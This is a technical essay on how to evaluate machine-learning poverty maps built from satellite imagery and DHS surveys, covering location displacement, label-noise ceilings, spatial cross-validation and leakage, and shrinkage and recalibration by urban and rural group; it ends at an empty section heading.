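Field teams usually record a cluster's position to within 15 metres, and the DHS then displaces it by up to 2 km in towns and 5 km in the countryside, though 1% of rural clusters can move by up to 10 km, according to the DHS Program's *GPS Data Collection*. Researchers often misstate these limits. Zheng and colleagues swap the urban and rural limits, and Yeh and colleagues give 10 km for rural clusters in general. Anyone who copied the swapped limits would look at too little land around each village and too much around each town.

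The DHS moves each cluster in a random direction by a random distance, with every distance up to the limit equally likely. Half of the rural clusters therefore lie within about 2.5 km of their published point. Across 40 surveys, Burgert and colleagues found average shifts of 0.96 km for urban clusters and 2.45 km for rural ones. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (2025) states the rule correctly but uses a formula that makes every point in the 5 km circle equally likely. That would put only a quarter of the rural clusters within 2.5 km, because a circle of that radius has a quarter of the area. The mistake affects any method that weights the land around a published point by the chance that the village is there.

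Yeh and colleagues trained their network on square images 6.72 km wide, each centred on the published point. Under the DHS rule, about a quarter of rural clusters have their true centre outside the image.

Displacement pairs the image of one place with the wealth of another. The label itself is unaffected, since the interviewers went to the right village and recorded what its households own. A model that could read true wealth perfectly from any image would predict the wealth at the published point, but the tester would compare that prediction with the wealth of a village some kilometres away. If the true wealth of the two places has a correlation of c, the highest possible r² is c² times the noise ceiling. With c = 0.95, the ceiling of 0.94 falls to 0.85.

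The effect of displacement thus depends on how quickly the thing being measured changes over a few kilometres. Michler, Josephson and colleagues tested this with weather data in *Privacy Protection, Measurement Error, and the Integration of Remote Sensing* (2022). They used exact household locations, which are not public, from World Bank surveys in six African countries. They linked farm households to nine weather products in ten ways, some based on exact locations and others on displaced points or whole districts. The team members who ran the regressions didn't know which data set was which. Displacement had little or no effect on the estimated relationship between weather and harvests, mainly because most weather grids are so coarse that a household moved by a few kilometres stays in the same cell. The researchers expected almost any displacement to make data on very local features, such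 as the vegetation in a single field, useless.

Village wealth lies between these cases. Night lights averaged over several kilometres are somewhat like weather, while a count of the metal roofs in one hamlet is like a single field. A larger image is more likely to contain the village, but it also contains more unrelated land. In case studies by Burgert and colleagues, the area within displacement range held between 2 and 18 times as many households as the surveyed clusters.

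*A High Resolution Urban and Rural Settlement Map of Africa* (2024) tests how much displacement matters for a map that classifies land as urban, rural or unsettled. It draws 20 possible true locations for each DHS cluster, with points near the published one more likely, and scores the map on each of the 20 sets. The new map did better on average than an existing one, but its score also varied more from draw to draw. A misplaced test point can lower a finer map's score more than a coarser one's, so testing only at the published coordinates may underrate the finer map.

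Displacement does little harm to labels that are district averages. In surveys released since 2009, the DHS has, where possible, kept displaced points inside the same second-level administrative unit, which is roughly a district. The clusters a map-maker assigns to a district therefore generally belong to it.

### What happened to scores when the noise changed

Yeh and colleagues tested the effect of displacement by adding more of it. They trained a model on about 20,000 African villages, moved the coordinates further at random, retrained the model, and scored it on test villages whose coordinates they had either moved further as well or left as published. Scores fell as the extra displacement grew, but much more slowly when the test villages kept their published coordinates. The network apparently learns fairly well from misplaced images, and much of the drop comes from testing it on them.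 The researchers did not have the true coordinates, so they extended the trend back to zero displacement and estimated that location noise lowers their model's r² by 0.07. In the simple formula above, a fall from 0.77 to 0.70 corresponds to a correlation c of about 0.95.

In countries that the model had not trained on, its predictions had an average r² of 0.70 with the village labels. Adding 0.07 for displacement gives 0.77. The DHS surveys in the study covered an average of 25.6 households per village, which puts the ceiling at about 0.94 under the variances assumed earlier. Dividing 0.77 by 0.94 gives roughly 0.82, so nearly a fifth of the variation between villages is still unexplained. Shared interview errors may explain a little of it, but most is probably the model's own error.

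Results from census labels are consistent with this. A full census has no sampling noise, and Zheng and colleagues had accurately located census data for small areas in Malawi and Mozambique. In Malawi, their model reached an R² of 0.87 for 2008 and 0.85 for 2018. In Mozambique, it reached only 0.74 and 0.73. With DHS labels in Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh, the same model averaged 0.66. Cleaner labels could account for part of the difference, but the census also supplied far more training data, and the countries differ. The Mozambican result is more informative because the model left about a quarter of the variation unexplained even though the labels had neither displacement nor sampling noise.

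Scores rise when researchers test predictions by district instead of by village. The r² of the model by Yeh and colleagues, for example, rose from 0.70 to 0.83. Averaging cancels the model's own errors as well as noise in the labels, so the rise alone doesn't show that the labels are noisy, though researchers often read it that way. Here, the noise variance is about 0.024, less than a fifth of the unexplained variance of about 0.13, so most of what the averaging removed was probably not sampling noise.

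District averages are also noisy because a survey visits only a few villages in each district. Yeh and colleagues built matching asset indices from the DHS and the LSMS, which interviewed an average of only 6.4 households per village. The district averages from the two surveys had an r² of 0.60. When two measures of the same thing have independent noise, the r² between them is the product of their two ceilings, so if the surveys were equally noisy, each would have a ceiling of about 0.77. The model's 0.83 exceeds that ceiling because the tester compared its predictions with survey values from the same villages, so the choice of villages could not cause a mismatch. For a programme that pays whole districts, 0.83 probably overstates the model's accuracy.

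Yeh and colleagues also compared the DHS averages and the model's predictions with district averages from censuses in eight countries. The survey was only slightly closer to the census than the model was. So some of the model's apparent error at district level is survey error, much of it presumably from which villages the survey sampled.

Label noise is most harmful when measuring change, because the difference between two survey values contains the noise of both. With 25 households in each round, the noise variance doubles to 0.048. If true changes had a standard deviation of 0.15, which is a variance of 0.0225, the ceiling would be 0.0225/0.0705 = 0.32. The models that Yeh and colleagues trained explained 15% to 17% of the measured changes in villages, and their simulation suggested that it would be hard to do much better with any model. A score that would be poor for levels of wealth may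 therefore be reasonable for changes in wealth.

Some researchers account for label noise during training. Yeh and colleagues gave more weight to LSMS villages where more households were interviewed. Zheng and colleagues had their model predict an error variance along with each wealth value, which reduces the influence of labels that the model fits poorly. Such methods may produce a better map, but they don't raise the highest possible score, which depends only on the labels used for testing.

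### Errors that raise the score

The ceiling formula assumes that the error in the label is unrelated to the model's predictions. Asset indices break this assumption because they count utility connections, and satellites detect signs of those connections. If two villages are equally poor but only one is on the grid, the index ranks that one higher, and a satellite model tends to rank it higher too.

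Suppose that the 0.40 of variance between villages consists of 0.30 from actual living standards and 0.10 from access to utility networks that has nothing to do with living standards. The sampling noise is 0.024 as before. Two models that each do their job perfectly then get these scores:

| What the model predicts | r² against the survey label | r² against living standards |
|---|---|---|
| Living standards alone | 0.71 | 1.00 |
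| The index's mix of living standards and utility access | 0.94 | 0.75 |

The worse map of poverty scores 23 points higher. Surveying more households doesn't help, because every household in the village has the same power line. The noise calculation doesn't detect the problem either, because it counts all of the 0.40 as true variance. Only a different measure of poverty, such as consumption, can reveal it.

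Interview error could have the same effect. If survey teams in remote areas overlook more of what people own, the labels for remote villages will be too low. Remoteness is easy to see in satellite images, so a model could learn to reproduce the error and get a higher score by doing so. Seidler and colleagues found that errors in ages increase with remoteness, but nobody has shown the same for assets.

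Aiken and colleagues devised a test for whether a map's errors are biased in a way that random noise wouldn't produce. They added random noise to the survey's wealth values until the mean squared error matched that of the satellite predictions, then compared how the noisy values and the predictions ranked urban and rural areas. Random noise alone tends to push poor rural areas too high in the ranking, because a place near the bottom has more room to move up than down.

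In most of the ten countries, the satellite map also ranked rural areas too high in wealth, though usually by less than the artificial map did. In the Philippines and the United States, it ranked them too low, which random error can't explain. The researchers suggest that the models treat built-up land as a sign of wealth and so miss poor people in cities. In such a case, attributing the error to noise would hide a fault that sends money to the wrong places.

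### When noise is a fair excuse

Label noise is a good explanation for a low score when the labels come from a handful of households, the test covers a narrow range of wealth, or the model predicts change. For example, a model that scores 0.50 among rural villages with 8 households each, where the ceiling is 0.67, would score 0.75 against perfect labels. Label noise is a poor explanation when a national model scores 0.45 against ordinary DHS clusters. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.94 raises that score to 0.48, and adding 0.07 for displacement raises it only to about 0.55.

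Most map-makers can test the excuse with data they already have:

- **Split the households.** Divide each cluster's households at random into two halves and correlate the two sets of averages. If the correlation is h, the ceiling for the full sample is 2h/(1 + h). With the variances used above, h would be 0.89 and the ceiling 0.94. This catches sampling noise and independent interview errors, but not errors shared by the whole cluster.
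- **Thin the test labels.** Recompute them from 12 households and then from 6, without changing the predictions. A model with a true r² of 0.74 would score 0.70 with 25 households, 0.66 with 12 and 0.59 with 6. If the analyst plots 1/r² against 1/n, the points fall on a straight line, and the value where 1/n reaches zero gives the score against noiseless labels.
- **Move the coordinates.** Repeat the experiment by Yeh and colleagues, or draw possible true locations as the makers of the settlement map did. If the score hardly changes, displacement is not what holds it down.
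- **Compare with random error.** Build an artificial map like that of Aiken and colleagues, and check whether the real map's errors favour towns or the countryside more than the artificial map's do.

The analyst should make these calculations separately for urban and rural clusters, because both kinds of variance can differ between them. In the study by Yeh and colleagues, scores were somewhat lower where households within a village differed more in wealth. Sampling noise would cause that, but so would a model that predicts less accurately in neighbourhoods of mixed wealth. The thinning test can help tell the two apart.

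A score above the ceiling is also a warning. It can happen by chance when the test set is small. Otherwise, the analyst has probably overestimated the noise, or information about the test clusters has leaked into training, for instance because the training data included some of their households.

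## Separating training places from test places

When a model scores above the noise ceiling, information about the test villages may have reached it during training. Map-makers try to prevent this by hiding some surveyed villages, training the model on the others and scoring it only on the hidden ones. Many use cross-validation, which divides the villages into five or ten groups, called folds, and hides each fold in turn, so every village is tested once. The score can depend heavily on which villages are hidden together. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, cite a map of forest biomass in central Africa whose R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on how it was tested.

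### Why a nearby village makes an easy test

Neighbouring villages tend to be about equally rich because they share roads, soils and markets. This is an example of spatial autocorrelation, the correlation between values of one variable at two places, which usually weakens with distance.

Suppose that the labels of neighbouring villages have a correlation of 0.7. A model that learned only to recognise which part of the country an image shows could predict each test village's label from the training village next to it and reach an r² of 0.7² = 0.49. In a district without training villages, the same model would be close to useless.

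The images can also overlap. With the 6.72 km tiles that Yeh and colleagues used, the images of two villages 3 km apart on an east–west line overlap by 55%, and a large network can memorise the shared area along with the training village's label. In *Morphology-Guided Cross-Task Coupling for Joint Building Height and Footprint Estimation* (2026), a study of building heights, about 80% of the cells surrounding a test cell would be expected to be training cells under a random split.

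Leakage happens when a model gets information about the test places that it won't have about the places on the finished map. Testing a model on villages near its training villages is therefore fair if every place on the map lies near a surveyed village, but misleading if the map covers a region that no survey reached.

Random splits can also lead a map-maker to pick the wrong model. *CITYREP* (2026), a benchmark that compares ways of representing urban areas as model inputs, found that random splits often raised scores and could change the models' ranking.

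### Five ways to split

| Split | What the tester hides | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Single villages anywhere | Accuracy in the gaps between surveyed villages |
| Grouped by district | All villages in some districts | Accuracy in a district the survey skipped, with surveyed districts around it |
| Blocks with a buffer | All villages in an area, while also dropping training villages within a set distance of it | Accuracy at least that far from any surveyed village |
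| Whole province | Every village in one province | Accuracy in a region that interviewers could not reach |
| Whole country | Every village in one country | Accuracy in a country with no survey |

Researchers often report more than one of these tests. Yeh and colleagues tested their models on held-out villages in the same country and on held-out countries. *Mapping subnational gender gaps in internet and mobile adoption* uses ten random folds to estimate the accuracy of its predictions where surveys cover many but not all areas, and held-out countries to estimate accuracy where there are no survey data.

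*A Proxy Consistency Loss for Grounded Fusion* (2026) tests air quality predictions on a checkerboard, training on alternate squares and testing on the rest, and larger squares make the test harder. For its poverty map of Africa, it splits the samples within each country, using 15,519 for training and 3,872 for testing, so the resulting score applies to countries with surveys.

Pettersson and colleagues built their folds so that no test image overlaps a training image. Their tiles are 6.72 km wide, so two tiles can't overlap if their centres are more than 9.5 km apart, the length of a tile's diagonal. They first put any two villages closer than that into the same group, which linked villages into long chains. Almost all of Burundi became one group, as did many villages along the Nile. They then split the large groups with a standard clustering algorithm and removed villages along the cuts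 until no village was within 9.5 km of another group. That left 67,829 villages. They assigned whole groups to five folds, balancing the number of villages from each country.

The model's R² of 0.75 on these folds therefore measures its accuracy in new areas of countries that mostly have training villages elsewhere. A 9.5 km gap between training and test villages prevents shared pixels, but wealth can be similar over longer distances. The surveys also displace the published locations, so two rural villages that appear 9.5 km apart could occasionally be real neighbours. To simulate aid programmes, the researchers split by country instead.

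### What the split changed in Sri Lanka

Algama and colleagues measured how much the split between training and test places matters when a programme uses a map to choose places. They used recall at a budget, which for a programme that can cover k places is the share of the k truly poorest places that are also among the k the model ranks poorest. Both lists contain k places, so each of the poorest places left out is replaced by a less poor one. One minus recall is therefore both the exclusion error and the share of chosen places that are not among the k poorest. When the budget covers a quarter of all places, choosing at random gives an average recall of 25%.

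The study covers all 13,985 of Sri Lanka's smallest administrative divisions. "Truly poorest" means lowest on its asset index from the 2012 census, which agrees only moderately with consumption poverty. The inputs come from 2013:

- call records from two mobile operators, such as the number of calls, how far people travel and whether they own smartphones;
- satellite and map data, such as night lights, vegetation and distance to roads;
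- 128 image features that a neural network extracted from satellite photographs.

The main model was a random forest, which averages the votes of 1,000 decision trees trained on different random samples of the data. The researchers ranked divisions by the model's predicted probability that each was poor. In the main test, they held out a random fifth of the country's 331 mid-sized divisions from training, with everything inside them, and repeated this 1,000 times.

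With a budget to cover a quarter of the small divisions, recall was 83% for the forest and 45% for a ranking by darkness at night. In a typical test set of roughly 2,800 small divisions, the forest would identify about 580 of the 700 poorest and the darkness ranking about 315.

Night lights were a weak baseline because the researchers ranked divisions by raw brightness without training a model. In Africa, Yeh and colleagues found that predicting a village's wealth from places with similar night lights worked nearly as well as their neural networks. The other simple baseline, which treated the most crowded divisions as the poorest, had a recall of 1.6%, far worse than chance. Reversing that ranking might have made a stronger baseline than night lights.

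| What the researchers hid | Recall at a 25% budget |
|---|---|
| Random small divisions | 87.0% |
| Whole mid-sized divisions | 82.9% |
| Western Province | 94.4% |
| Southern Province | 80.9% |
| Sabaragamuwa Province | 79.3% |
| North Central Province | 58.8% |
| Uva Province | 57.8% |
| Northern Province | 46.1% |

The model missed 13.0% of poor divisions under random splitting and 17.1% under the stricter split, a 4.1-point drop in recall. The gap is probably small because the stricter split still leaves most test places within a few kilometres of labelled ones. Sri Lanka's mid-sized divisions average about 200 square kilometres, roughly 14 km across, and four-fifths of them stay in training each time. Algama and colleagues add that places on either side of a division border can be alike and can share phone towers.

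Even the 83% is probably higher than a survey-based map of the country would achieve. In each round of training, the model had census labels for about 11,000 small divisions, far more places than a household survey visits.

Hiding a whole province lowered recall much more in some cases, but not all of the drop comes from distance. In these tests the model ranks places within one province, which can be harder than ranking them across a country with clearly rich and poor regions. Scoring the model from the main test separately within each province would show how much of the drop comes from this narrower comparison. The researchers suggest that infrastructure, livelihoods, past conflict and phone coverage may explain the differences, but they did not test this. Northern Province's recall rises to 97% if the budget covers three-quarters of its divisions, but choosing divisions at random would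 reach 75%.

Places that differ from their surroundings are harder to predict, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation 0.08). The average error was 10.8% higher in the third of divisions that differed most from their eight nearest neighbours than in the third that differed least. Adding inputs that measure these differences raised recall by only 0.17 points. Predictions ranked rural divisions better (0.76) than urban ones (0.52).

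Algama and colleagues warn that their image features may contain information from the test labels. They have no record of what the image network was trained to predict, or of whether its training excluded the test divisions. The network had two output units, which would be consistent with classifying divisions as poor or not poor. If it learned to do this from all 13,985 divisions, the 128 features it produces for a test division already contain some information about that division's label, and splitting the data afterwards cannot remove it.

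Recall for the 25 poorest mid-sized divisions was 86% with all inputs, 69% with satellite and map data alone, and 67% with phone data alone. Only the version with all inputs included the image features, so its 17-point advantage over satellite and map data alone could come from combining phone and satellite data, from the images, or from leakage. Until someone retrains the image network for each split, 69% is the safer figure for a map without phone data.

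### The dispute over random splits

Ecologists, who map forests and species in much the same way, have argued longest about how to split training places from test places. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, argue for spatial blocks. They simulated 100 landscapes on a grid of 50 × 50 cells, in which a species' abundance depended on four environmental variables. They trained a random forest on each landscape and took its error on the other 99 as the true error. Random folds greatly underestimated this error, while blocks and buffers came closer. The model's errors were correlated over about 10 cells. Blocks had to be considerably larger than that distance, but a buffer of roughly that distance was enough.

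A model can use any input that varies smoothly across the map as a stand-in for location. In a poverty map, rainfall might stand in for "the north". The model would then predict well between surveyed northern villages but fail in another country with a rainy south. In a test that predicted the range of the Douglas fir, accuracy kept falling with distance from the training data, far beyond the 220 km at which the model's errors stopped being correlated. Roberts and colleagues think the relationships between inputs and outcome probably change from region to region.

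Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reject spatial blocks for judging a finished map. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon, 928 by 1,642 km, as the truth, so they could compare each estimate of map error with the actual error. They drew 500 samples of 500 cells in each of three ways, with the cells spread evenly, placed at random or bunched together. Random folds gave almost unbiased estimates for the even and random samples but were too optimistic for the bunched ones. Spatial folds and buffers were too pessimistic in all three cases.

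The buffered test gives pessimistic results partly because its buffer is 350 km, a distance chosen to exceed the range of autocorrelation. For a test point in the middle of the region, the buffer removes about a quarter of the land from training. With 500 random samples, an average cell is about 28 km from the nearest sample, so the buffered test is far harder than predicting the cells in the actual map.

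The two simulations define the true error differently. Roberts and colleagues ask how well a model predicts in a new landscape, while Wadoux and colleagues ask how accurate one map is over the area its samples cover. Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, traces much of the disagreement to this difference. Roberts and colleagues concede that random folds may be fair for predictions within the same area, and that blocks can force a model to predict for conditions missing from its training data. Wadoux and colleagues agree that random folds make a map look more accurate than it is when the samples are clustered.

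Aiken and colleagues tested poverty maps in ten countries by holding out a random quarter of the surveyed places in each, repeating this 100 times and averaging the scores. They preferred random to spatial splits because random splits are more consistent across countries and better match how governments would use the maps, in places the survey covers. This is a sound choice for a national map built from a full DHS survey. Wadoux and colleagues recommend testing maps on a probability sample, in which every place has a known chance of selection. DHS clusters are a random or stratified random sample, so a random quarter of them comes close to this standard if the analyst applies the survey's sampling weights. However, the resulting score is an average and doesn't cover areas that interviewers could not enter.

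The argument doesn't extend to the worldwide map by Chi and colleagues, which covers 79 countries that have no survey in the training data. They tuned the model's settings with spatially stratified folds, according to *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2021), an earlier version of their paper.

Linnenbrink and colleagues propose building folds in which test points are about as far from the training points as places on the map are from their nearest sample. They repeated the Amazon experiment with four layouts of samples. The matched folds estimated the map's error reliably when samples were random, missed some areas, or were bunched. When an entire region had no samples, both the spatial and the matched folds underestimated the error, because the new region differed from anything in the data. So a good score on hidden provinces or countries doesn't guarantee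 accuracy in a place unlike all of them.

They propose limiting both the map and its accuracy score to the area of applicability, meaning the places whose inputs differ from the training data no more than the test places' inputs did. In the simulation, this brought the estimated errors closer to the true ones.

### Choosing a split and checking for leakage

1. **Decide where people will use the map.** For gaps between surveyed villages, start with a random split. For unsurveyed districts or provinces, hide whole districts or provinces, and for unsurveyed countries, hide countries.
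2. **Compare distances.** Calculate how far each populated grid cell is from the nearest surveyed village, and how far each test village is from the nearest training village. If the test distances are mostly shorter, the test is too easy, and larger blocks or a buffer will help. If they are mostly longer, it is too hard.
3. **Set the final test villages aside first.** Choose the model and its settings by cross-validation among the remaining villages, using the same kind of split.
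4. **Keep test labels out of every step.** Retrain any image network that learns from survey labels for each fold, or use one that never saw them.
5. **Look for shared data.** Check for overlapping images, phone towers that serve both training and test places, and surveys of the same village in different years.
6. **Shuffle the labels.** Assign the wealth values to villages at random and rerun everything, including the image network. The r² on hidden villages should be close to zero. A clearly higher value means that test labels are leaking into training.
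7. **Try a model that knows only latitude and longitude.** Rolf recommends a comparison of this kind. If the satellite model barely beats it under a random split, the images add little beyond location.
8. **Report accuracy by distance.** Group test villages by their distance from the nearest training village and give a score for each group, so that a ministry can look up the accuracy to expect in its own unsurveyed districts.

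## Choosing the score and checking it group by group

Map-makers also have to choose how to score predictions for the villages hidden from the model. They often cite a high R² as a sign of quality, according to the World Bank's development blog, but a map can have a high national R² and still barely distinguish one rural village from another. This matters for any programme looking for the poorest villages, because most of them are rural.

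### Town and country in one score

In the country used for the noise calculations, the variance between places is 0.40, on a scale where the variance between households is 1. Suppose 0.25 of the 0.40 comes from the difference between urban and rural places, and the other 0.15 from differences among places of the same type. If half of the places are urban, the average urban place is 0.5 above the national average and the average rural place is 0.5 below it.

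A model whose only input is whether a place is urban or rural would predict +0.5 for every urban place and −0.5 for every rural one. The labels have a variance of 0.424, including sampling noise, so the model's R² would be 0.25/0.424 = 0.59. That is within the 0.56 to 0.76 range that Pettersson and colleagues found in eight recent papers on satellite wealth maps.

Such a model would be of little use to a ministry looking for the poorest fifth of places. Nearly all of these places are rural, and they make up about 40% of rural places. Since the model gives every rural place the same score, the ministry would have to choose among rural places at random, and would find only about 40% of the places it was looking for.

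Suppose a satellite model reaches an R² of 0.70. Its mean squared error is 0.30 × 0.424 = 0.127. If the errors are about the same size everywhere, the earlier calculation gives an R² of 1 − 0.127/0.174 = 0.27 inside towns and inside the countryside. In general,

R² inside the groups = 1 − (1 − R²)/(1 − s),

where s is the share of the label variance that lies between the groups, here 0.59. With the same s, a national R² of 0.65 corresponds to 0.15 inside the groups, and 0.80 corresponds to 0.51. If wealth follows a bell curve within each group, the model with an R² of 0.70 would find about 60% of the poorest fifth of places. That is a large improvement on 40%, and much more than the rise in R² from 0.59 to 0.70 suggests.

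Pooling countries raises the score in the same way. If two such countries are on a common wealth scale and one is richer than the other by one household standard deviation, pooling them raises the R² from 0.70 to 0.81 without improving any prediction. A score for all of Africa therefore can't be compared with a score for one country.

### Ten countries with one set of image features

Aiken and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much this matters in real maps. They used the same 4,000 image features in all ten countries, so differences between countries don't come from different ways of processing the images. The features come from MOSAIKS, a public data set made by running satellite photographs through a shallow neural network with random, untrained weights. For each country, they fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The labels were the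 DHS wealth index in seven countries, an asset index in Mexico, household income in the United States and estimated consumption in India.

The national R² ranged from 0.47 to 0.70 across the ten countries. In every country, the rank correlation among urban places, rural places or both was more than 0.09 below the national rank correlation. The highest in any country was 0.74 among urban places and 0.82 among rural ones. The maps ranked urban places better than rural ones in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and rural places better in the other seven countries.

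Aiken and colleagues also report the correlation between wealth and being urban. Its square is s, so the formula above can estimate the R² inside the groups, averaged over urban and rural places. The last column of the table compares two simulated aid programmes for the poorest 20% of places, one using the map and the other using the survey.

| Country | National R² | Share of variance between town and country | Estimated R² inside the groups | Rural share of chosen places, map minus survey (percentage points) |
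|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.26 | −4.2 |
| Peru | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.24 | −4.9 |
| Honduras | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.20 | −3.5 |
| Mexico | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.54 | −1.7 |
| Nigeria | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.48 | −2.4 |
| Indonesia | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −1.3 |
| Kenya | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 | −3.3 |
| India | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.45 | −0.7 |
| United States | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.45 | +2.1 |
| Philippines | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 | +3.3 |

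Colombia has the highest national R² and the Philippines the lowest, but Colombia's map probably separates places of the same kind no better than the Philippine map does. Mexico and Honduras have the same national R², but the estimated score within groups is 0.54 for Mexico and 0.20 for Honduras.

The researchers also trained a model on the same images to predict only whether a place is urban, and used its output to rank places by wealth. In Indonesia, this ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with wealth, against 0.78 for the model trained on wealth. In Honduras, the figures were 0.75 and 0.82. Much of what the wealth models learned in these two countries was how to recognise a town. This was not true in India, where the urban model reached only 0.26 and the wealth model 0.74.

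A network trained for the task might do better within the groups than a linear model on random features, and Tan and colleagues say such networks can capture more complex patterns. However, Yeh and colleagues had already used trained networks to examine accuracy within urban and within rural areas in Africa, and Aiken and colleagues describe their own result as a replication of that work.

### Shrinkage toward the mean

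Even the best possible model makes poor places look richer than they are, and rich places poorer. Let t be a village's wealth and p the prediction, both measured from the national average. The best prediction, in the sense of the smallest mean squared error, is the average wealth of all villages whose images look the same to the model. What remains, t − p, is then uncorrelated with p, which has two consequences:

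- The covariance of p and t equals the variance of p.
- R² equals var(p)/var(t).

The line that predicts p from t has the slope cov(p, t)/var(t), which is therefore also R². If wealth and predictions follow a joint bell curve,

average prediction for villages with wealth t = R² × t.

At an R² of 0.70, the model's predictions for villages 2 standard deviations below the mean are, on average, only 1.4 standard deviations below it. This happens because some less poor villages look just like these from above, and the model has to give them all the same value.

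When villages are grouped by predicted wealth, the model shows no bias. The villages it places at −1.4 have an average wealth of −1.4. A map-maker who makes only this check will therefore miss that the predictions for nearly all the poorest villages are too high.

In a country with a large gap between town and country, the model overestimates the wealth of the poorest villages even more. In the example country, a village 2 standard deviations below the national mean is almost certainly rural. The model can identify it as rural but explains only 27% of the variation among rural villages, so its prediction is much closer to the rural average than to the village's true wealth. It places the village about 1.1 standard deviations below the national mean instead of 1.4.

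In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) measured shrinkage in a model that predicts the wealth of African villages, as scored by the International Wealth Index. They used about 69,000 survey clusters, five random folds and a 50-layer image network. The R² was 0.74 to 0.76, and the average slope of predictions on labels was 0.79, a little above the 0.75 or so that the formula gives.

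Shrinkage also affects studies that use a map to measure the effects of aid. If a programme raised village wealth by 5 points on the index, a researcher comparing predictions for treated and untreated villages would find a gain of about 4 points.

### Undoing the shrinkage

The simplest corrections stretch the predictions away from the mean. Dividing each prediction's distance from the mean by the slope, 0.70 in the example, makes the average prediction correct for villages at every level of wealth. Dividing it by the square root of R², 0.84, gives the predictions the same spread as the true values. The table shows both corrections under the bell-curve assumption.

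| Version of the map | R² | Average prediction for a village at −2 | Places below a line that 20% are truly below | Places below a line that 5% are truly below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 0.70 | −1.4 | 16% | 2.5% |
| Stretched to the true spread | 0.67 | −1.7 | 20% | 5% |
| Stretched to a slope of 1 | 0.57 | −2.0 | 24% | 8% |

All three versions rank the villages in the same order, so the choice between them matters only for levels, such as the number of villages below a fixed line. The version as trained finds only half of the very poorest villages, and the version with a slope of 1 counts too many. Choosing by R² alone would always favour the version as trained.

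Researchers can also change how the model is trained. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud tried a method from earlier work that adds a penalty based on whichever fifth of villages has the largest average error. The slope rose to 0.99, but the R² fell to between 0.67 and 0.70. This loss is about as large as expected, since the formula gives an R² of 0.67 after stretching the predictions of a model with an R² of 0.75 to a slope of 1.

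Another correction adjusts each prediction according to how common similar predictions are, and needs no retraining. For averages over second-level administrative regions (roughly districts), the correction raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the average absolute error from 2.67 to 2.39 index points. In regions with at least 100 clusters, the slope reached 0.99. These tests used random folds, so the correction may work less well in areas far from any survey.

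### Which group errors are faults

Because of shrinkage, any imperfect map will make the poorest villages look too rich when an analyst groups villages by surveyed wealth. But a best predictor would have an average error of zero in each group known in advance, such as urban and rural places, provinces or farming zones, if it could identify the group. A clear average error in one of these groups is therefore a fault that may be fixable.

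Aiken and colleagues found that, across ten countries, the models predicted too much wealth in rural areas and too little in urban ones. The penalty in ridge regression probably contributes to these errors, and so does the difficulty of telling some towns from villages in the images.

The comparison with random noise showed that errors in rank went both ways. The maps of the Philippines, the United States and Nigeria ranked rural places too low in wealth, while those of Honduras and Indonesia showed no significant difference.

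Only errors around the cut-off affect who gets aid from a programme. In Nigeria, the simulated programme for the poorest 20% gave rural places 2.4 percentage points less than their share by survey wealth, even though the map ranked them too poor on average. The average rank error alone would have suggested that they would get more than their share.

The researchers attribute the misallocation to two causes. Shrinkage raises the predicted wealth of poor rural places, which moves aid to towns, while the models' reliance on built-up land as a sign of wealth moves aid to the countryside. They tested this by correlating the misallocation with measures of each cause over 100 random splits. Most of the correlations were weak. The strongest were −0.31 for shrinkage in Kenya and 0.47 for reliance on urban appearance in the United States, so the explanations are plausible but not well established.

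Giving the countryside the wrong share is also a smaller problem than missing the poorest places. The share was off by at most 4.9 percentage points, in Peru, while the nationwide programmes found only 54% to 71% of the poorest fifth of places. Programmes for the poorest fifth of rural places found 38% to 73% of them, and programmes for the poorest fifth of urban places found 46% to 65%. Choosing places at random would find 20%.

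### What recalibration repaired

Aiken and colleagues tried two corrections. In mean calibration, they added one constant to all rural predictions and another to all urban ones, so that each group's average matched the training data. This removed most of the average error and raised R² by up to 0.02. It also sent more aid to rural areas in every country, which helped where those areas had been getting too little. In the Philippines and the United States, where rural areas were already getting too much, it could make the misallocation worse, and in Mexico it created an excess.

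Threshold calibration uses a separate cut-off for each group, so that urban and rural places receive the same shares as in the training data. The resulting shares matched those based on survey wealth, within the margin of error, in all ten countries. This is the safer fix for a programme with a fixed number of places, but it assumes that the training places are representative of the country.

Both repairs require the urban or rural status of every place on the map. When the researchers predicted that status from satellite data, neither repair improved the allocation much. Neither repair changes the ranking of rural villages, because every rural prediction moves by the same amount. A quota can therefore send the right share of money to rural areas but still give it to the wrong villages.

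### Poor, rural and dependent on one sector

Besides comparing urban and rural areas, it is worth checking errors by regional wealth and by how diversified the local economy is. Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, studied where models for East Africa go wrong when they predict for areas without surveys. The models overestimated welfare in poor regions, rural areas and places whose economy relies on a single sector, and tended to underestimate it in richer, more urban and more diversified places.

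Shrinkage alone would produce the error in poor regions. The errors in rural and single-sector places are more worrying, because a map-maker can often identify such places beforehand, and a good model should not be wrong about them on average. These places may also look least like the training data.

Ru and colleagues tested whether models that account for location would remove these biases. The spatial models improved accuracy overall, but the gains were marginal where the ordinary models did badly. A map-maker comparing two models should therefore check the change in score for each group, since a higher national R² may come entirely from places that were already easy to predict. Ru and colleagues conclude that poor and rural areas need more representative training data and better satellite measures, which a more sophisticated model can't replace.

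### Accuracy among the poorest places

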